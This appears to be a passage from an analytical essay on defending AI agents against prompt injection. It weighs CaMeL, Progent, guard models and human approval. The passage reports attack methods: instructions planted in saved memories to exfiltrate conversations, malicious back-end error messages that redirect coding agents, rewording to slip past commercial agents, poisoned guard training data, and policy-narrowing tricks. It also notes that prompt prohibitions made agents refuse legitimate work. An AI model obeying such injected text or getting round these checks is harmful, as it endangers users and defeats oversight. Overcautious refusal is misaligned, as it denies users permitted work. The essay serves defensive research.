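The payment agent's planner reads only the message, and its program uses the variables when it runs. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the labels attached to the variables, so a policy can check where the account number came from. Without such a policy, a stranger could still supply the wrong number.

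The repair reduces task completion much less than CaMeL itself does. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The security argument covers only systems in which each agent reports to a single agent above it. Extending it to agents that share a memory or message each other freely would require further work.

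### Writing to what the system trusts

Progent and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes text copied from a web page that adds extra instructions to the clipboard, the attacker's words become part of that request. In Progent, the model that writes the first policy could then include a permission for the attack, and the solver wouldn't flag it because it only compares later policies with the first one. A runtime could label pasted text as untrusted, but people often paste instructions that they want an agent to follow.

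Attackers can gain more lasting access through saved memories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a malicious document or website made the app save an instruction in its "Memories" feature. ChatGPT then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the addresses of invisible images. The paper classes this as a failure of tamper resistance, because Memories is supposed to hold the user's own preferences and third-party text should not have been able to change it.

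A successful attack does more damage if it persists. Suppose an assistant reads one malicious page a day, and each page has a 0.2% chance of compromising it. If a successful attack affects only that day's work, the user can expect 0.7 compromised days a year. That rises to about 106 if the first success plants an instruction that nobody notices.

The paper puts an attack on Amp, a coding agent, in the same class. That attack let an outsider run arbitrary commands. NVIDIA's rule against agents editing their own configuration files guards against this kind of tampering.

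#### Trusted for one purpose only

Sometimes an agent has good reason to trust a source, but only on certain subjects. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies software projects in which different teams control different components. A coding agent working on an app's front end has to read error messages from the back end to fix problems. The back end has the authority to report its own condition, but not to decide what happens to files and passwords on another team's computer. An attacker who controls the back end can use an error message to instruct the agent to change those files or passwords.

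The researchers tried ten attacks on five models, using versions of the same app in four programming languages. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). They succeeded less often in commercial coding agents: 61.3% in Codex and 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products resisted several attacks that named explicit commands or file paths, but some of these worked after the researchers reworded them as general diagnostic advice.

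Another experiment kept the attack text identical and changed only where the agent encountered it:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A static debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The models apparently gave much more weight to text that resulted directly from an action they had just taken. Fu and colleagues tested only defences in the prompt. General warnings did little, while explicit prohibitions stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work.

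The study didn't test fixed rules, so it doesn't show that they fail here. But it exposes a problem with labels that can only be "trusted" or "untrusted". If a developer marks the back end as trusted, whoever controls it can direct the agent, but if she marks it as untrusted, a strict policy may stop the agent from acting on legitimate error messages. Fu and colleagues suggest tying each message to the authority of the component that sent it. Conflux works on a similar principle. It requires permission from everyone who influenced an action, so it would also block honest advice from a back-end team that has no access to the front end.

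Learned checks can also be attacked through their training data. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that an insider who can alter a guard's training data could probably plant a hidden weakness without testers noticing.

### Checks that depend on a model

A guard that looks for injections has to read them, so an attacker can include text aimed at the guard, such as a claim that an earlier check has already cleared the input. Narisetty and colleagues cite OWASP's guidance on this point.

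Withholding tool results from the guard, as Claude Code's auto mode does, gives the attacker less control over what the guard reads. But if the proposed action is to send an email or run a script, the email or script may still include text the attacker wrote. Even a guard that resists every known attack can't meet the third requirement, because nobody can verify it against an exact specification.

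#### When a model writes the policy

Shi and colleagues tried several models for writing Progent's policies. Attack success on AgentDojo was 1% with the best model and under 5% with all of them. The gate and the rest of the system stayed the same, so the differences came from the policies the models wrote.

Progent updates its policy in three steps:

1. A model looks at the user's request and the latest tool call, but not the result, and decides whether the policy may need to change.
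2. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. The solver sends any proposal that adds permissions for approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that this still relies on a language model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The second step does, but the third step limits the damage as long as whoever approves the new permissions makes good decisions.

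Shi and colleagues simulated a careless approver by approving every added permission. They wrote one attack that gave the policy model a conditional instruction and another that reminded it to permit the tools the attack needed, and they also used AgentVigil, an automated attack method. The success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% mainly show that GPT-4o resisted these particular attacks, because the solver gives no protection when someone approves every added permission. If the system had refused every addition, no wording could have added a permission.

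Refusing expansions leaves another possible route, which follows from Progent's update rule, although these tests didn't target it. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account because the assistant hasn't found the invoice yet. The stranger's email then persuades the policy model to restrict payments to the stranger's account. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one and A the set of tool calls that each allows,

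A(P′) = {payments to the stranger} ⊆ A(P) = {payments to anyone}.

The new policy only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically. It blocks the plumber's payment and allows the fraudulent one, while Progent's formal guarantee still holds.

Progent also accepts fixed policies written by people, and the model can't permit anything these policies forbid. A fixed rule against paying unfamiliar accounts would stop this attack, though someone would again have to decide how to handle legitimate payments to new accounts, such as a new plumber's.

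### When a person is the final check

Many systems send difficult decisions to the user. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can then target the user's judgement too. They also expect frequent requests to cause approval fatigue, although they didn't measure it.

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, users refused 7% of ordinary requests and paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous ones. That is only about twice the rate, though the figures come from different groups.

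Neither figure proves that repetition made people careless. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable, and some testers may not have understood the commands. To measure habituation, researchers would have to plant dangerous requests at different points in a long session and see whether people catch fewer of the later ones.

A defence's reported result can depend on how careful the human reviewer is assumed to be. Progent reports 0% attack success with manual approval, on the assumption that the reviewer is security-conscious, never allows unrestricted payments and rejects malicious recipients. Many real users would be less careful.

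#### Fewer requests

One remedy is to ask for approval less often, but even rare requests add up. In Progent's tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, a task with ten independent updates would have a 46% chance of interrupting the user at least once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to planning methods that need fewer approvals because they take the labels into account. Asking less often saves time, but it improves security only if people read the remaining requests more carefully or the software makes the other decisions well.

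#### Approval of the exact action

A careful user can still approve the wrong thing if the approval request is misleading. If the agent writes the request, an injection could make it describe a payment to the stranger as a payment to the plumber. It would be safer for ordinary software to write the request from the actual tool call and show the account number, the amount and the source of each.

The approval should also cover only what the user saw. The runtime could save the tool's name and arguments with her approval, compare them with the call just before it runs, and accept the approval only once. If the account number had changed, she would have to approve the payment again. For a command such as "run the tests", the runtime should also save the contents of the test files, which the agent may have edited. Approving an expanded policy in Progent carries more risk, since the new permission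 can apply to later calls.

None of this helps the user judge whether an unfamiliar account belongs to her plumber. It only ensures that she answers the right question.

### Whether fixed checks are easier to repair

Supporters of fixed checks can cite *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as an example of how to make such a repair. The paper states exactly which property is required, identifies the step where it failed and adds a rule that restores it. If the interpreter enforces the rule correctly, no rewording of the attack can put a tool's output into another agent's instructions. A developer who found a similar weakness in a guard could retrain the guard, but would then need new tests to estimate how often it still failed.

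The interpreter doesn't always enforce the rule correctly, though. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's labels. This simplified program shows the problem:

```
account = saved_account_1
if email_mentions_new_bank:
    account = saved_account_2
```

If the email doesn't mention a new bank, the last line never runs. CaMeL may then leave the account labelled as trusted, even though the email helped determine which account the program uses. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw, so a mislabelled value could end up in a message that is supposed to be free of outside influence.

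Both sides can cite this example. A fairly small, deterministic component still contained a mistake that weakened its guarantee. But researchers could find the mistake by reasoning about the rules, and they know what kind of change would fix it. The attacker in this program can also choose only between two accounts the user has already saved.

The advantage shrinks as the trusted computing base grows, because a reviewer might be able to verify a small policy checker but not a whole operating system or a general-purpose package service.

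Checks outside the model remove part of the weakness when their policies and labels come from sources the attacker can't influence. When a model writes the policy from an email, or a tired user approves it, much of the weakness moves to that model or user.

### Audits and flaw records

The published evidence doesn't clearly show how much of it moves in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks and finds incomplete mediation in three, tampering in two and human error in two. But these cases were chosen to illustrate security principles, so the counts don't show how common each failure is.

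Independent auditors with access to a deployed system's code could list every route to a protected action and test whether each one passes through the check. They could try to change the policy, labels and memories using content that an outsider controls, and record which decisions depend on a model or a person. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests would show how often real users approve them.

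Companies could also publish a record of every flaw in their enforcement software, including its cause, how long it took to fix and whether a similar attack worked later. They would need to do the same for their guard models and report how widely they use each system, since a widely used system will attract more attacks.

If supporters are right, flaws in fixed checks should become rarer as developers repair them, and should seldom return in another form. If critics are right, new flaws will keep appearing at a similar rate, mostly in the labels, model-written policies and human approvals that the checks depend on.
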